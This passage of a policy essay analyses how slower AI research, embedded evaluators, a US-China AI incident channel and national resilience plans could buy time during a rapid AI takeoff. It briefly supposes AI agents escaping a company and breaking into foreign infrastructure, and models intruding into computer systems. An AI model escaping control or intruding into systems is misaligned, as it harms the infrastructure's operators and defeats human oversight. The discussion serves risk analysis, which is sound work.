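Slower AI research would lengthen T. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for gaining an extra year or two. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress with each other, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter also called for a slower pace.

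Whether an extra year adds slack depends on when it comes. A year gained before the recursion starts does not change T, so it helps only if governments use it for preparations such as monitoring. A slowdown during the recursion lengthens T. For example, a takeoff that covers five years of ordinary progress lasts six months at ten times the ordinary pace, but two years at two and a half times that pace.

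Slower progress may also take longer to notice. In the four-month example, halving the pace leaves five months of slack if detection still takes two months, but only three if detection takes four. A pause in software research could even shorten a later takeoff if companies kept adding chips during the pause, as Forethought warns about Plan A.

Evaluators embedded in a company could see in real time if it handed its research over to AI. This would shorten D for anyone they told, but a foreign government would benefit only if the evaluators, or the government they reported to, shared the information with it.

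The nearest official equivalent is a voluntary accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, and to aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. The planned controls, meant partly to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, might reveal an accident sooner. But the announced milestones do not require a company to report that it has automated its research, nor do they give China access.

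President Trump has refused to slow AI down, saying in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also said that "we have to be careful".

Some American politicians want to go much further than Amodei. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer. Wang warned that people could lose control of superintelligence and urged AI researchers to leave the "default path".

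Slowing one country's research could let its rival catch up. Noahpinion's list therefore includes extending the American lead over China, to gain time for managing risks and leverage in negotiations. A country that is a year ahead can use some of that time to take precautions without losing its lead. But China has more reason to fear a one-year American lead than a three-month one, so extending the lead could bring on a crisis sooner.

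Sarah Kreps objects to slowness for a different reason. In her essay in Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states are unsure what their rivals can do. A faster and more transparent race might therefore be more stable. Miles Brundage takes the opposite view in the same collection, because he thinks competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, because a fast race between secretive projects would shorten the ambiguous period but also give rivals less time to find out what was happening.

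### The line between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). After another summit in September, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical statements, in which the White House promised the next exchange by November and Beijing promised it in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

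The channel could shorten D after an accident. If AI agents escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington could warn Beijing before Chinese officials concluded that they were under attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

A state that had started a recursion in order to win would have no reason to report it. But its rival could still use the channel to ask about a suspicious project, demand an inspection or propose a pause. A quick and credible answer might prevent a mistaken attack.

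Progress since September has been modest. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would advance the dialogue there. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the aims he gave included sharing methods for testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel for serious incidents. After the meeting, the Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

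As of early December, there was no public sign that the channel was working or that the dialogue had held a separate session. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or an AI-enabled intrusion. If "incident" were defined narrowly, neither government would have to report the early signs of recursive self-improvement.

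Governments can set up a hotline quickly when they want one. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement on 20 June 1963 and had the line working on 30 August, about ten weeks later. But they set it up only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow their existing communications were.

A working line also doesn't help if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology argues for regular contact before an emergency.

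The Shenzhen meeting may have produced one more restraint. Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that a human must be involved in launching any major military operation, AsiaOne reported. According to VOA, no written statement included this. If the understanding covered sabotage, it would rule out an automatic attack triggered by software. But a government might not count tampering with a training run as a major military operation, and an officer could satisfy the rule by approving a computer's recommendation within ten seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations without clear limits on which decisions humans must make.

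### Surviving second place

A government that expects to survive losing the race has less reason to attack in a hurry. Submarines that could survive a surprise attack gave Cold War leaders time to deliberate, because those leaders no longer had to launch their bombers and missiles at the first warning.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, combines resilience and countermeasures, and draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. It is meant to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes and to leave American leaders as many options as possible in a world with advanced AI, rather than to win the race or slow it.

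Under Mazarr's similar plan, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would also formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Mazarr admits that they trust each other too little for promises alone to remove their fears. The mutual sabotage in Root's basic model supports this doubt.

Mazarr would therefore combine the promises with better intelligence on Chinese AI and enough investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind. His top priority is resilience, which includes much stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and plans to keep society running during a disruption. He also wants to preserve the ability to retaliate, so that no country could expect to attack with impunity.

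Better defences could postpone the point of no return. If a rival's AI would be able to shut down a country's power grid four months into a takeoff, they might delay that ability by months or make it less decisive. They would also reduce the country's loss if it missed the chance to sabotage the rival. In the one-year takeoff, with an even chance that the threat is real, halving that loss extends the longest time worth spending on checking the threat from about two weeks to almost four.

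Secure nuclear forces might do more than anything else to reduce the fear of losing. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani do, provided that states deploy their forces well. A government that shared his confidence could take months to investigate. But Mueller warns in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so secure forces gain time only if leaders trust them.

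Protection also takes money and effort before anyone knows whether an attack will come, and Mueller adds that an attacker can target whatever weak points remain. RAND sees a reason to invest in it anyway, because countries and companies that handle damaging AI incidents well may gain a competitive advantage if such incidents become more common.

Hendrycks and Khoja object that an opaque and heavily hardened race would invite panic and uncontrolled escalation. This is a serious problem for one part of Mazarr's plan, which is to conceal and disperse AI infrastructure. Doing so would lengthen a rival's detection lag and could close its window for sabotage sooner. It would also make location checks and inspections harder to agree on. If China did the same, the United States would find it harder to get the better intelligence Mazarr wants.

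The objection is much weaker against protecting hospitals, power grids and nuclear submarines, since doing so does not make an AI project harder to observe. A state could protect these first and leave its largest data centres where rivals can count them. But it would remain exposed to a maiming attack, and a government that already expected one would probably not accept that risk.
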